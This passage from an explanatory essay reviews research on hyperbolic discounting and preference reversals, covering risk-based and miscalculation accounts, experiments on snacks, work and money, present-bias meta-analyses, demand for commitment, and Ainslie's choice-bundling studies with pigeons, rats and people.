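| Half a day | 40 | 40 | 52.5 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 50 | 60 | 80 |

At the start, the two women would make the same choices. If offered 60 immediately or 100 the next day, both would take the 60, while planning to wait for the 100 when the same choice is three days away. Both show a static reversal, but only the first woman abandons her plan when the time comes.

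The second woman's ranking can't change, because surviving to a later date raises the chances of both rewards by the same factor. LL stays ahead by a ratio of four to three. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) argue that she should even become more resolved as the date approaches. LL's lead does grow from 5 to 20, but only because both values quadruple.

Halevy (2005) proves a more general version in *Diminishing Impatience*. Whatever pattern the risk follows, a person who updates her beliefs correctly keeps to her plans if and only if her underlying time preference is exponential. This extends Strotz's result to rewards that can disappear. It also means that a declining discount rate measured on one day doesn't establish that a person's plans will fail.

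Halevy gives a simple example with two kinds of promise, those that people keep and those that they break. Suppose the chance of a broken promise is one half and a woman has no time preference. She values a promised 100 tomorrow at 50, so she takes an immediate 60 instead. If both rewards are a month or more away, she values the 60 at 30 and the 100 at 50, so she plans to wait for the 100. A β-δ discounter with β at 0.5 and δ at 1 would make the same choices. But if someone does offer her the 60 a month later, she learns that the promise was the kind that people keep. She then values the next day's reward at the full 100 and waits for it.

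People choosing between cheques in Ainslie's demonstration may have reasoned similarly about whether a cheque dated three years ahead would be good. Halevy cites a 1956 experiment by Alvin Mahrer in which children chose delayed rewards more often after gaining more reason to trust the person promising them. Death is a less promising explanation for the curve, since an adult's risk of dying rises with age. But Halevy shows that someone unsure how frail she is could still expect her risk to fall, if surviving teaches her enough about her health to outweigh the effect of ageing.

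This is a strong objection to inferring broken resolutions from questionnaire answers, but it doesn't explain why people break resolutions. Between Sunday and Wednesday, the smoker learns nothing that makes her future health benefits less likely. If she had discounted them only for risk, she would have refused the cigarette.

### Risks that do produce reversals

Dasgupta and Maskin wanted to explain actual changes of mind, so they considered uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Their example is a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are the better meal but will probably ripen later, and either crop might ripen early.

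Suppose the raspberries (SS) are due in two days and the blackberries (LL) in three. As judged at the outset, each has a 20 percent chance of ripening early on each day before its due date. The bird halves the value of food for each day of delay. At the start, the raspberries are worth 18 to it and the blackberries 22.5, so it watches the blackberries. If neither has ripened early by the second day, the raspberries are ready and worth 60, while the blackberries are certain to take another day and are worth 50, so the bird switches to the raspberries.

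If the arrival times had been fixed, this exponential discounter would have preferred the smaller, sooner reward (SS) all along. The larger, later reward (LL) was attractive at first because it might have ripened early, but that chance has now passed. Switching to SS is sensible and leaves the bird better off. The switch also isn't impulsive by Ainslie's definition, because the bird has learned something about its options.

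Dasgupta and Maskin also suggest that natural selection turned such sensible switching into an urge, which misleads animals and people when the arrival times are unusual. In that case, the urge produces a true reversal. Anyone who thinks that Sozou's curve is built into people could give a similar answer. Halevy raises the possibility that people apply a fixed rule of thumb about risk even when an experimenter tells them there is none. But people who follow a rule regardless of the evidence don't do the updating that kept the second woman to her plan. Uncertainty would then explain why the hyperbolic curve evolved, and people with that curve would break their resolutions just as Ainslie describes.

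People may also reverse their preferences because they give extra weight to certainty. Someone might prefer a sure $60 to an 80 percent chance of $100, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of $100 to a 25 percent chance of $60. The second pair is the first with both chances cut to a quarter, so a person who maximises expected utility would choose the same way in each. Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, assumes that today's reward is certain and that a promised one becomes less likely with delay, and proves that a person who maximises expected utility never reverses as time passes, while a person who gives certainty extra weight does. The reversal happens because the smaller, sooner reward becomes certain once it is available, whereas the day before both rewards were uncertain.

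*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) proposes asking whether people prefer to commit themselves in advance or keep their options open. This should distinguish risk-averse planners from tempted ones, because people who expect temptation have a reason to commit, while those who expect to learn more have a reason to stay flexible. The test works less well for naive people, who don't expect temptation and so see no reason to commit.

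### Money that shrinks without a delay

Miscalculation, like risk, could produce hyperbolic choices even if a person's preferences don't change. To work out what $50 in a year is worth, she has to combine an amount with a length of time, and she may do it badly. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) tested this with problems that required the same arithmetic but involved no delay.

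In one experiment, 500 people completed 18 choice lists about delayed payments, with delays of up to seven years. Each list offered a fixed later payment of between $40 and $52 against a series of falling earlier amounts. The point at which a person stopped choosing the earlier money showed what she thought the later payment was worth. The same people also completed 18 matching lists that the experimenters call atemporal mirrors. Where the original list offered $50 in 12 months, the mirror offered $50 reduced 12 times, by 4 percent each time, and paid immediately. The delayed payments were hypothetical, but participants had a one-in-five chance of a bonus that could depend on a mirror choice.

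A mirror has a correct answer. Fifty dollars shrunk by 4% once is worth $48, and shrunk by 4% 12 times it is worth about $30.60. Impatience can't justify a different answer, because there is no wait.

People's errors in the mirrors followed a hyperbolic pattern. They undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times, as if the first few steps mattered most. In the delay lists, the annual discount rate implied by people's choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of delay. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 steps, 86 percent as much. Enke and colleagues compared only the task each person did first, so practice on one task can't explain the resemblance.

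They then fitted the β-δ model to the mirror choices and estimated a δ of 0.96, which matched the true rate of shrinkage, and a β of 0.85. In a study of delayed payments, economists would ordinarily take that β as good evidence of present bias, but in the mirror choices it reflected only mistakes.

The same people tended to err in both tasks. After Enke and colleagues removed the differences due to the problems themselves, a person's valuation of a delayed payment correlated at 0.34 with her valuation of its mirror, across 18,000 decisions. This correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, but the measures are noisy. In an earlier study, people's answers to identical questions about delay, asked several months apart, correlated about as strongly.

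### Doubt, inconsistency and harder sums

The mirrors show that miscalculation can produce a hyperbola. To test whether it does so when choices involve delays, Enke and colleagues looked for signs of error in those choices. They gave 645 people 12 lists of choices about hypothetical money and 500 others 12 lists about food-delivery vouchers, with delays of up to a year. The vouchers were real, but each participant had only a one-in-four chance of receiving one, and each voucher was valid for seven days.

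After every list, participants said how sure they were that their choices reflected what the later payment was worth to them. They expressed some doubt about 75 percent of the money decisions and 83 percent of the voucher decisions. When they saw the same list twice, they answered differently about 60 percent of the time.

People's choices were more hyperbolic when they had these doubts. As the delay in the money lists rose from about one month to seven years, the implied annual discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 in decisions people doubted, but only by a factor of 2 in decisions they were sure of. When people were both sure and consistent, the decline was a tenth as large as in the remaining decisions. Enke and colleagues infer that valuation errors cause at least 90 percent of the decline.

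That figure depends on treating the confident, consistent answers as representative of what everyone would choose without errors. Ainslie could object that an adult who follows a rule of discounting money at the bank's interest rate would also answer confidently, consistently and almost exponentially.

Another treatment avoids this problem by changing the difficulty directly. For 302 people, the experimenters wrote either the amounts or the dates as sums, so that $40 became "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", and allowed 25 seconds for each list. Average doubt rose from 21.7 to 35.2 percent, and the choices became more hyperbolic. The experimenters introduced the sums and the time limit together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, it is hard to see why a sum would make anyone's preferences less steady.

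Some researchers question the mirror method, which Oprea first used on lotteries. The re-analysis *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* attributes the similarity between lotteries and their mirrors to the 75 percent of participants who had made mistakes on comprehension questions. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, makes the same criticism, which Oprea disputes. The criticism concerns the lottery experiment, so it doesn't directly undermine the results on delay. But it suggests that the 0.34 correlation may simply reflect participants who were careless in both tasks.

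### The length of a wait and its distance

Errors of this kind make people insensitive to how long a wait is. That insensitivity does not explain a preference reversal, because the wait between the smaller, sooner reward and the larger, later one stays the same length as both come nearer.

Suppose a woman takes 20 percent off a reward for any six-month wait and 30 percent off for any twelve-month wait. If she considers a year as a whole, she values $100 at the end of it at $70 today. If she splits the year into two six-month waits, she discounts the $100 to $80 and then to $64. Psychologists call this subadditive discounting because people discount more in total when they divide a delay into parts.

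Suppose a person's monthly discount rate is lower over a year than over six months. An experimenter who measured every delay from today would find that her rate falls as the delay grows, and might call her discounting hyperbolic. But if she takes off the same 20 percent for a six-month wait whether it begins today or in five years, her preference between two rewards a fixed time apart will not change as both draw nearer.

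Read (2001), in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, ran three experiments in which participants chose between rewards, and found strong subadditivity but no decline in impatience. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, found the same subadditivity when participants named a matching amount instead. They also found weak evidence of increasing patience, though they thought subadditivity alone might explain all their results. Enke and colleagues later found subadditivity only in decisions that people were unsure about, and just as much of it in mirrors.

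In a model by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, a perfectly patient person forecasts how good future events will be, but her forecasts get noisier with distance. She sensibly gives noisier forecasts less weight and relies more on what she would expect of events in general. If that expectation is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, her average estimate of a reward is its true value divided by 1+*kt*. She would reverse between 60 and 100 just as a hyperbolic discounter does, because her forecast of LL is still noisy when her forecast of SS has become precise. But she wouldn't want to bind herself, because she would trust her later estimates more. Enke and colleagues point out that such models tie the noise to the passage of time, so they can't explain the mirrors without some reinterpretation.

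*Complexity and Time* itself reports the results that most clearly limit the miscalculation theory. Some of its lists delayed both payments by a further four or six months, which is the comparison that matters for a reversal, and people became more patient. Their implied annual discount rate fell by 4.2 percentage points in the original delay task, by 3.1 in the later money lists and by 4.1 in the voucher lists. In the mirrors, adding the same number of steps to both payments raised the rate by 3.8 points. The shift towards patience was also no larger in decisions people doubted or when the arithmetic was harder.

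Enke and colleagues still find a real present bias, though a much smaller one than the shape of the discount curve suggests. Participants answered on only one occasion, so the study did not observe whether their preferences changed over time.

The rewards were also not very tempting. Choosing a hypothetical $40 gives a person no immediate pleasure, and even a valid food voucher has to be exchanged for food before she can eat. Enke and colleagues think choices about consumption may be just as hard to calculate, but they didn't test any. The smoker doesn't seem to be struggling with a calculation when a colleague holds out the packet.

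### Pigeons, and adults who look exponential

Ainslie's main reply to both theories is that animals show the same curve. Pigeons learn about delays by waiting through them, not from stated figures. In his 1981 experiment with Herrnstein, pigeons changed their preference when both delays lengthened together, which they would not have done if they were insensitive to the length of a wait.

The pigeon experiments also count against the updating version of the risk theory. An experimental apparatus delivers its grain reliably, so a bird that learned from experience should come to treat the risk as negligible. A minority of Ainslie's pigeons also pecked a key to remove the earlier reward, which would gain nothing for a bird that expected to keep to its plan. Neither point rules out an inherited urge of the kind Dasgupta and Maskin propose, or a sense of time that blurs with distance, but both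 of these allow real reversals.

Human adults are harder for Ainslie to explain. When researchers fitted curves to individual adults' choices about money, an exponential fitted better than a hyperbola for roughly half of the adults. Ainslie acknowledged this in 2021 and replied that these adults had presumably been hyperbolic as children and had learned to compensate. The evidence that young children discount hyperbolically gives the reply some support. It would be more convincing if there were evidence of the compensation apart from the choices it is meant to explain.

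If adults who discount exponentially are simply better at the arithmetic, they should also correctly value the mirrors, in which a payment shrinks 12 times but arrives at once. If they are following a rule about money and time, it wouldn't apply to the mirrors, and many of them should make the usual hyperbolic mistakes there. The correlation between people's answers on the mirrors and on delayed payments supports the arithmetic explanation, at least for small sums of money, but it isn't specific to the adults whose choices were exponential.

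## Do people's preferences reverse as a reward comes near?

The cleanest evidence that nearness alone can reverse a preference comes from pigeons. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) let six hungry birds choose between two keys. A peck on the green key gave two seconds of access to grain after a delay, *D*. A peck on the white key gave four seconds of access after *D* plus four seconds. Every trial lasted a minute whatever the bird did, so a bird couldn't get more meals by choosing the quicker reward.

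When *D* was a hundredth of a second, all six birds preferred the smaller portion. Ainslie and Herrnstein then tried delays of up to 12 seconds, over 320 sessions in 11 months, and all six came to choose the larger portion on most or all trials. The gap between the portions was always four seconds, so a bird that discounted exponentially would have kept choosing the same portion. The hyperbolic formula gives the portions equal value when *D* is 4 − 1/*k* seconds, so a bird that at first prefers the smaller portion should switch before *D* reaches four. The birds switched somewhere between a hundredth of a second and eight seconds, a range too wide to test the formula closely.

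When *D* returned to a hundredth of a second, four birds went back to the smaller portion, but two kept choosing the larger one. The curve doesn't explain why those two didn't switch back. They may have got used to the white key.

None of these birds chose twice about the same meal, so none of them reversed an earlier choice. The minority of Ainslie's 1974 pigeons that pecked a key to remove the small, immediate portion came closer to doing so. A bird that takes the small portion whenever it can, but pecks beforehand to prevent the offer, has different preferences at two moments in the same trial. The other birds may have had the same conflict but not learned what the key did.

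### Three questions on two days

Most research on people also lacks that second choice. Sprenger (2015), in *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, complains that economists have mostly collected "hallmarks" of inconsistency, such as static reversals, instead of checking whether people depart from their earlier choices. Sayman and Öncüler (2009) did follow people over time, but could name only three earlier studies that had done so.

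Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, worked out what such a study has to measure. Suppose an experimenter asks a woman three questions:

- **A**, today: $100 now, or $105 in a week?
- **B**, also today: $100 in four weeks, or $105 in five?
- **C**, four weeks later: $100 now, or $105 in a week?

B and C involve the same two payments, while A and C involve the same delays on different dates. Halevy defines three properties that require answers to match.

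| Property | Answers that match | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | A and B | a static reversal |
| Time consistency | B and C | a dynamic reversal |
| Time invariance | A and C | her attitude to the same delays has changed |

Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if her answer to A matches her answers to both B and C, then her answers to B and C must match each other. So nobody can violate just one of the properties. A static reversal therefore guarantees a dynamic one only if the woman's preferences are time invariant. Most earlier researchers had assumed time invariance without testing it.

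People can easily fail to be time invariant. Suppose the woman would wait for the $105 in both A and B, but her rent is due on the day she answers C, so she takes the $100. She has gone back on her plan even though her first two answers were stationary. Her rent explains the change, not her discount curve, and a questionnaire given on the first day would have missed it.

Halevy put such questions to first-year economics students who met every week for a tutorial, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. The students chose between $100 on one date and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. In the first experiment, they knew they would choose again after four weeks and that a coin toss would decide which choice counted. In the second, they chose again after five weeks, but nobody had told them beforehand that they would.

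| Properties that held | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Only stationarity | 25 | 12 |
| Only time consistency | 15 | 3 |
| Only time invariance | 12 | 6 |
| None | 24 | 16 |

By this count, 48 percent of the students in the first experiment and 42 percent in the second were time consistent. If a difference of one dollar doesn't count as a change, the figures rise to 60 and 56 percent. By that looser count, about half of the inconsistent students in the first experiment had stationary preferences, like the woman with the rent to pay.

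A hyperbolic discounter whose curve stays the same should be in the fourth row and be more impatient about today than about next month. Only three students in the first experiment and five in the second fitted this description. These low counts probably understate how many students were present-biased, because a present-biased student whose answers also wavered a little from month to month would have ended up in the last row.

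The direction of the changes is more favourable to Ainslie. Among the inconsistent students, 37 of 61 in the first experiment and 22 of 34 in the second became more impatient when the payment was immediate. Neither majority is large enough on its own to rule out chance, although the combined 59 of 95 would be unlikely if the direction were random. But 18 of the 37 students in the first experiment had taken every immediate payment on at least one of their lists, and Halevy suspects that many such students were short of cash.

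In *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017) asked 240 people in rural Nigeria to make the same three kinds of choice about vouchers. About 43 percent were time inconsistent, but only 24 percent violated both time consistency and stationarity, as hyperbolic discounting requires. For nearly half of these people, one violation was towards present bias and the other was away from it. People who were time inconsistent but did not violate stationarity had less access to informal credit and had lost more wealth between the two rounds, so lack of money probably explains some of their changes of mind.

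### Revised plans in Malawi and China

If nearness causes reversals, people should revise their plans more in favour of an earlier reward the closer it is. Giné, Goldberg and colleagues (2016) tested this in rural Malawi in *Revising Commitments*. Farmers and their spouses divided 2,000 kwacha, about a month's wages, between a payment two months away and another a month after that. Whatever they left for the later payment earned interest. Interviewers then returned without warning on a randomly chosen day, between 2 and 16 days before the first payment, reminded 661 people of their original division and let them change it.

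Sixty-five percent changed it. Of these, 52 percent moved money to the earlier date and 48 percent moved it to the later one, which looks more like people changing their minds in general than being tempted by earlier money. But people visited in the last six days moved about 125 kwacha more towards the earlier date, roughly 6 percent of the total, than people visited before then. This difference may understate how much immediate money tempts people, since the payment was still at least a day away at every visit.

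Giné and colleagues also compared these revisions with static reversals from the first interview. People who showed more present bias in that interview later moved more money to the earlier date, unless their answers suggested that their need for money varied with the season. This is some of the best evidence that static reversals predict dynamic ones. But the static answers were noisy. Some people left less for the later date when the interest rate rose, which suggests they hadn't followed the task, and these people also gave more inconsistent answers about near and far dates.

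Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, followed 697 Chinese high school students from low-income families and found strong present bias for both money and food. When the students chose on the day of the earlier payment instead of in advance, they took 7 percent more money and 4.2 percent more food on that day. Their money choices predicted body mass, smoking, drinking and school performance better than their food choices did. This is some evidence that a separate set of choices can predict people's conduct, but the predictions used measures of time preference in general, which include ordinary impatience as well as present bias.

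### Snacks, work and an annoying noise

Money is an awkward reward for testing Ainslie's account because someone who takes $100 today doesn't have to spend it today. If she can borrow and save freely, she should compare the experimenter's offer with the interest rate at her bank, so we learn little from her answer about when she wants to enjoy anything. Sprenger therefore puts more weight on experiments with food, work and other things that people consume or do on a particular day.

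The best-known of these is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998). Participants chose a snack to receive a week later, and about 50 percent picked a healthy one. When the day came, the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again, and only about 20 percent picked a healthy one. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) recount in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that far more people switched to the unhealthy snack than away from it. They don't dispute the results, but they argue that researchers have drawn conclusions from such experiments too easily.

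Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger compared choices about money with choices about work in an experiment published in 2015. Participants were largely consistent about money, but when the time came to do dull tasks, they put off more of the work than they had planned. By Strack and Taubinsky's rough summary, people who had planned to do half of the work on the earlier date did about 45 percent of it then. Halevy objects that the participants made their plans in a laboratory and their later choices online, so the setting changed along with the delay.

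In *Choice reversal without temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) designed a test in which discounting should produce no reversals. Students had to listen to 20 minutes of an annoying noise once, immediately, in two weeks or in four weeks. The noise was the same on every date, so anyone who discounts future discomfort, whatever the shape of their discount curve, should always have wanted to delay it as long as possible.

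Only 7 percent of the 161 students who completed the study ranked the dates in that order. About two-thirds wanted to listen immediately, perhaps to get it over with. Two weeks later, the 90 students who hadn't yet heard the noise ranked the remaining two dates again. Of the 72 who had planned to listen that day, 13 now wanted to wait. Of the 18 who had planned to wait, 7 now wanted to listen. In all, 22 percent showed a dynamic reversal, and 41 percent had shown a static reversal at the outset.

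Casari and Dragone think uncertainty explains much of this, since a student can't know in advance how tired or busy she will be. They deliberately removed the choice between a small immediate benefit and a larger later one, so their experiment doesn't show that temptation is unimportant in other settings. It does give an idea of how often people change their minds without that temptation. A study of snacks or cigarettes that found 22 percent of people reversing their preferences, in both directions, would therefore be weak evidence for hyperbolic discounting.

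### How large the average bias is

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. The studies all had people divide a budget between two dates instead of picking one reward. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely between studies, and researchers had somewhat over-reported present bias. After correcting for this, Imai and colleagues found an average β between 0.90 and 0.99 for work and no evidence of present bias for money.

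*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies and a wider range of methods. It estimated β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. Present bias was weaker for work than for rewards that people consume, which fits the idea that it concerns experiences more than payments.

The 60/100 example shows what these averages mean for a resolution. If δ is 1, the person plans to wait for the larger-later reward (LL) of 100 whenever the smaller-sooner reward (SS) is below 100. Once SS is available immediately, she gives in if it is worth more than 100 times β.

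| β | Size of SS that would reverse a plan to wait for 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.938 (money) | 94 to 100 |
| 0.750 (other rewards) | 75 to 100 |
| 0.5 (the earlier examples) | 50 to 100 |

With an average β, the person would wait for LL when SS is 60. Average present bias therefore explains lapses only when the two rewards are fairly close in value, at least at the stakes experimenters offer. It could still explain why someone puts off a tax return until tomorrow. To explain why a smoker who values her health far above any cigarette still smokes, a researcher would need to show that her β is well below average, or that present bias is much stronger for cigarettes than for snacks and dull tasks.

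### Whether the choice is sure to count

The averages may understate present bias because experimenters usually ask many questions and then carry out one answer at random. A participant who decides to put off her work today may have only a one-in-ten chance of being held to that decision. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, tested whether this uncertainty weakens present bias.

In Reddinger's study, online workers divided 360 counting tasks between a Wednesday and the following Wednesday. They made one set of choices on the Monday before and another on the first Wednesday, when the work was about to start. In one group, each choice had a 10 percent chance of taking effect. In another, the workers knew which rate of exchange between the two weeks would apply, and before choosing on Wednesday they learned whether that day's choice would take effect. Reddinger analysed only the Wednesday choices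 that took effect.

When the choice had a 10 percent chance of counting, β was 0.895, close to earlier estimates for work, but it fell to 0.281 when the choice was certain to count. On that second estimate, a person planning to wait for a reward of 100 would instead take any immediate reward above 28. Many more workers left almost all of the tasks to the following week than had planned to on Monday.

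The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.19, so the true β could be as high as about 0.65. Certainty may also be only part of the cause. Workers who knew the rate of exchange, but had only an even chance that Wednesday's choice would count, had a β of 0.336, which is almost as low. Perhaps having only one rate to consider made it easier to take the decision seriously. Even so, the experiment gives good reason to suspect that the usual method understates temptation.

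In an older experiment that Reddinger describes, Keren and Roelofsma found the same pattern with imaginary money. When both payments were certain, 82 percent of people preferred $50 immediately to $55 in four weeks, but only 37 percent preferred the $50 when both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks. When each payment had a 50 percent chance of arriving, the figures were 39 and 33 percent, so the static reversal nearly disappeared.

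This fits Ainslie's account imperfectly, because in his formula halving the chance of both rewards should halve both values and leave the preference unchanged. The results fit better with the previous section's theory that people give extra weight to certainty, since an immediate reward is usually also certain. A cigarette in a colleague's outstretched hand is both immediate and certain, so experimenters have to vary delay and probability separately to find out which matters.

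### Changes of mind that need no inconsistency

Strack and Taubinsky raise a more basic problem by showing that people with consistent preferences can produce even a large, one-sided shift like the one in the snack experiment.

Suppose a woman will probably be in an ordinary mood next week, in which case she will slightly prefer the unhealthy snack. Its value to her will exceed that of the healthy one by 1. But there is a 20 percent chance that she will have overeaten and crave something healthy, in which case the unhealthy snack will be worth 5 less to her. In advance, the average difference between the unhealthy snack and the healthy one is

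$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times(-5)=-0.2$$

She therefore picks the healthy snack for next week. When the day comes, there is an 80 percent chance that she will want the unhealthy one. Her tastes and her attitude to time never change, but every week she plans to eat healthily and usually doesn't, because she learns which mood she is in only on the day.

If everyone were like her, all the participants would have chosen the healthy snack in advance, but only half did. Strack and Taubinsky match the actual figures by assuming that 62 percent of people know a week ahead what mood they will be in. A fifth of these people choose the healthy snack both times. The other 38 percent don't know, so they all plan to eat the healthy snack. About 50 percent therefore choose it in advance and 20 percent on the day, and all those who change their choice switch away from the healthy snack.

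It seems unlikely that so many people know a week ahead whether they will have overeaten. But the objection doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Suppose a person prefers *x* to *y* in advance, and that on the day she will be in circumstance *s* with probability *p<sub>s</sub>*. If she is consistent, her advance choice requires only that

$$\sum_s p_s\,[u_s(x)-u_s(y)]>0$$

where *u<sub>s</sub>* is how much she values each option in that circumstance. If she prefers *x* in even one circumstance, that preference could be strong enough to outweigh all the others. In the snack experiment, the craving for healthy food has to be more than four times as strong as the usual preference for the unhealthy snack. Choices reveal which snack she prefers on the day but not how strongly, so they can't exclude this.

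Choices between two options can therefore rule out consistency only if the person prefers *x* in advance and *y* every time on the day. Strack and Taubinsky prove that the same test applies to choices along a scale, such as how much work to do today, if each person has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. They know of no experiment on revised plans that has found such a complete reversal.

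The size of β is just as uncertain. For a set of choices like those in the experiment on work, Strack and Taubinsky calculated β under 14 combinations of assumptions about what people learn, when they learn it and how quickly extra work becomes more unpleasant. The results ranged from 0.15 to 8.17, where anything above 1 means people favour the future over the present. Most results were less extreme, but even those lay on both sides of 1.

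New circumstances matter in practice. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger twice measured people's tendency to switch to unhealthier food, and the two measurements correlated at only 0.2 to 0.33. Stable differences between people therefore explain no more than 11 percent of the variation in switching. The rest could come from changes in appetite, new information or carelessness.

The objection also applies to the Malawian experiment. The interviewers' visits were randomly timed, but people visited later also knew more about how much money they would need on the payment date. The pigeons' choices are harder to explain this way. All six birds initially took the small portion when it was immediate, and four did so on virtually every trial when that delay was tested again. With a long enough delay, the birds took the larger portion on most or all trials. If a bird's choices within one trial would match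 those it made in separate trials, this pattern comes very close to the complete reversal that Strack and Taubinsky require.

The objection also overlooks that the smoker, unlike the woman in the snack example, may not want to keep her choice open. The woman in the snack example chooses the healthy snack in case she turns out to want it. She would gladly keep the choice open, because always eating the healthy snack would leave her worse off, by 0.8 on average, than choosing on the day. On Sunday the smoker expects to want a cigarette on Wednesday and resolves not to give in, so she may prefer not to have the choice on Wednesday. An experimenter who records only each woman's two choices can't detect this difference.

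### Putting a price on each choice

Choices would be more informative if they also showed how strongly people prefer one option to another. Strack and Taubinsky suggest asking people, both in advance and on the day, how much money they would give up to get their preferred snack. The money should come out of a later payment, so that people aren't choosing between food and immediate cash. If a person's preferences are consistent, and her appetite today doesn't affect how much she values a later dollar, the amount she gives in advance should equal the average of the amounts she gives on the day.

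Suppose that the woman will pay $1 on ordinary days to have the unhealthy snack, and $5 to have the healthy one when she craves it. On average, the healthy snack is worth 20 cents more to her:

$$0.2\times\$5-0.8\times\$1=\$0.20$$

If she offers 20 cents for the healthy snack a week ahead, her preferences are consistent even though she will usually change her mind. If she offers $1, they are inconsistent, because she values the snack more in advance than she does on average when the time comes, and learning about her mood can't explain the difference.

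The method assumes that the sums are small enough for each extra dollar to be worth about the same to the participant, and that nothing she learns in the meantime changes how much she expects to value the later money. A large payment to someone with an unpredictable income would not meet these conditions. Experimenters could also use work instead of money, asking people to trade work today against work a year from now, since people are unlikely to learn much in a week about how busy they will be next year.

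In a 2019 study, Augenblick and Rabin used prices of this kind, asking people how much unpleasant work they would do for various amounts of money to be paid later. Suppose a woman asked a week ahead wants $10 to do some extra tasks. If her β is 0.9 and she is otherwise consistent, she will want $10 divided by 0.9, or about $11.11, on average when the work is imminent. Strack and Taubinsky think the study plausibly meets their conditions, and they cite it among those that found people to be inconsistent and only partly aware of their inconsistency.

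Studies like these make it likely that some people really have inconsistent preferences. They don't establish that the curve is hyperbolic, since β-δ discounting predicts the same rise in price. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask people for their prices at several times before the work and see whether the prices rise gradually or all at once.

### Paying to be held to a plan

Expecting temptation gives people a reason to restrict their later choices, whereas those who expect only to learn more would rather keep their options open. Economists have therefore looked for people who accept such restrictions, or even pay for them.

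In Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's field study in the Philippines, a bank offered customers a savings account that limited access to their money. Giné and colleagues report that women who had shown present bias in earlier hypothetical questions were more likely to accept the account, as Strotz's reasoning would predict. But demand for commitment is often low. In another study that Halevy cites, only 11 percent of smokers took up a savings account designed to help them quit smoking.

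Low demand for the account doesn't prove that few people have inconsistent preferences. A naive smoker sees no need for it, and even a smoker who foresees her lapses may refuse it in case she needs the money for an emergency. Casari and Dragone found demand for both flexibility and commitment in one experiment. Of 114 students, 38 percent offered money for the right to change their plans later, while about 25 percent chose to raise the penalty they would pay if they refused to listen to the noise.

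Accepting a commitment isn't proof of inconsistency either. Carrera and colleagues found in 2022 that noise in people's decisions can lead them to choose commitments they have no use for. If a restriction seems to have almost no downside, a person who misunderstands the offer or answers without much thought may accept it. When few people have a real reason to accept, such mistakes can make up a large share of acceptances.

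The link between changing plans and wanting commitment is also weak. In Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's experiment, people who were more present-biased about work were more likely to want a commitment, but Sprenger reports that measured inconsistency explained only about 5 percent of the variation in demand for commitment. Strack and Taubinsky add that combining data on changed plans with data on commitment choices still doesn't determine β, because people who choose a commitment may also have learned something new by the time they revise their plans.

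## Do personal rules work by bundling choices?

A personal rule, unlike a locked savings account, leaves the temptation within reach. Ainslie's explanation of how such a rule can still hold makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people become more patient when a single decision settles a whole series of rewards. The second is that they become more patient even when every later choice stays open, because they see the present choice as a precedent. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but there is much less for the second, which willpower depends on.

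### One decision, several rewards

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats a choice between two levers. One immediately delivered between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar solution, an amount that varied from session to session. The other always delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In some sessions each press produced one reward, while in others it produced the chosen reward three times, in six-second cycles, before the rat could choose again.

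The rats chose the delayed portion more often when each press brought three rewards. The difference was clearest when the immediate portion was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, since the rats had strong preferences at the other sizes. Adding up hyperbolic values predicts a shift in this direction. If a rat is indifferent between 75 microlitres now and 150 in three seconds, its *k* is one third per second. With three rewards per press, the immediate portion would have to be about 90 microlitres to match the delayed one. An exponential discounter would still be indifferent at 75.

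A press that brings three rewards also brings three times as much sugar. People discount large amounts less steeply than small ones, a pattern researchers have rarely found in animals, so what looked like an effect of bundling in earlier experiments on people may have been an effect of amount. Stein and Madden (2021) therefore kept the totals fixed in *Choice bundling, unpacked*. They asked 252 people online to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, each in one, three or nine instalments. With three instalments, a person might choose between payments of about $167 (now, in three weeks and in six weeks) and payments of about $333 (in three, six and nine weeks). The researchers adjusted the interval from question to question until the two plans seemed equally good.

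The table gives the average interval people accepted, along with calculated predictions for someone who would wait 266 days for a single payment.

| Instalments | Interval accepted | Adding hyperbolic values | Adding exponential values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | 266 days | 266 days |
| 3 | 443 days | 407 days | 266 days |
| 9 | 715 days | 653 days | 266 days |

Two earlier animal experiments, including one that Stein ran with rats in 2013, had also found more patience with larger bundles. Stein and Madden used the hyperbolic formula to make a prediction for each person, and the average error was only about 10 percent. But the errors had a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about eight, so the formula predicted the group average much better than it predicted individual results.

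The results also fit the hyperbola better than the β-δ model. Both predict that bundling increases patience, but under β-δ discounting the effect soon levels off. For anyone who would wait at all for the single $1,000, which requires a β above 0.5, the β-δ model predicts that going from three instalments to nine would lengthen the acceptable interval by at most about 23 percent. The hyperbola predicts 60 percent, and the average interval grew by 62 percent.

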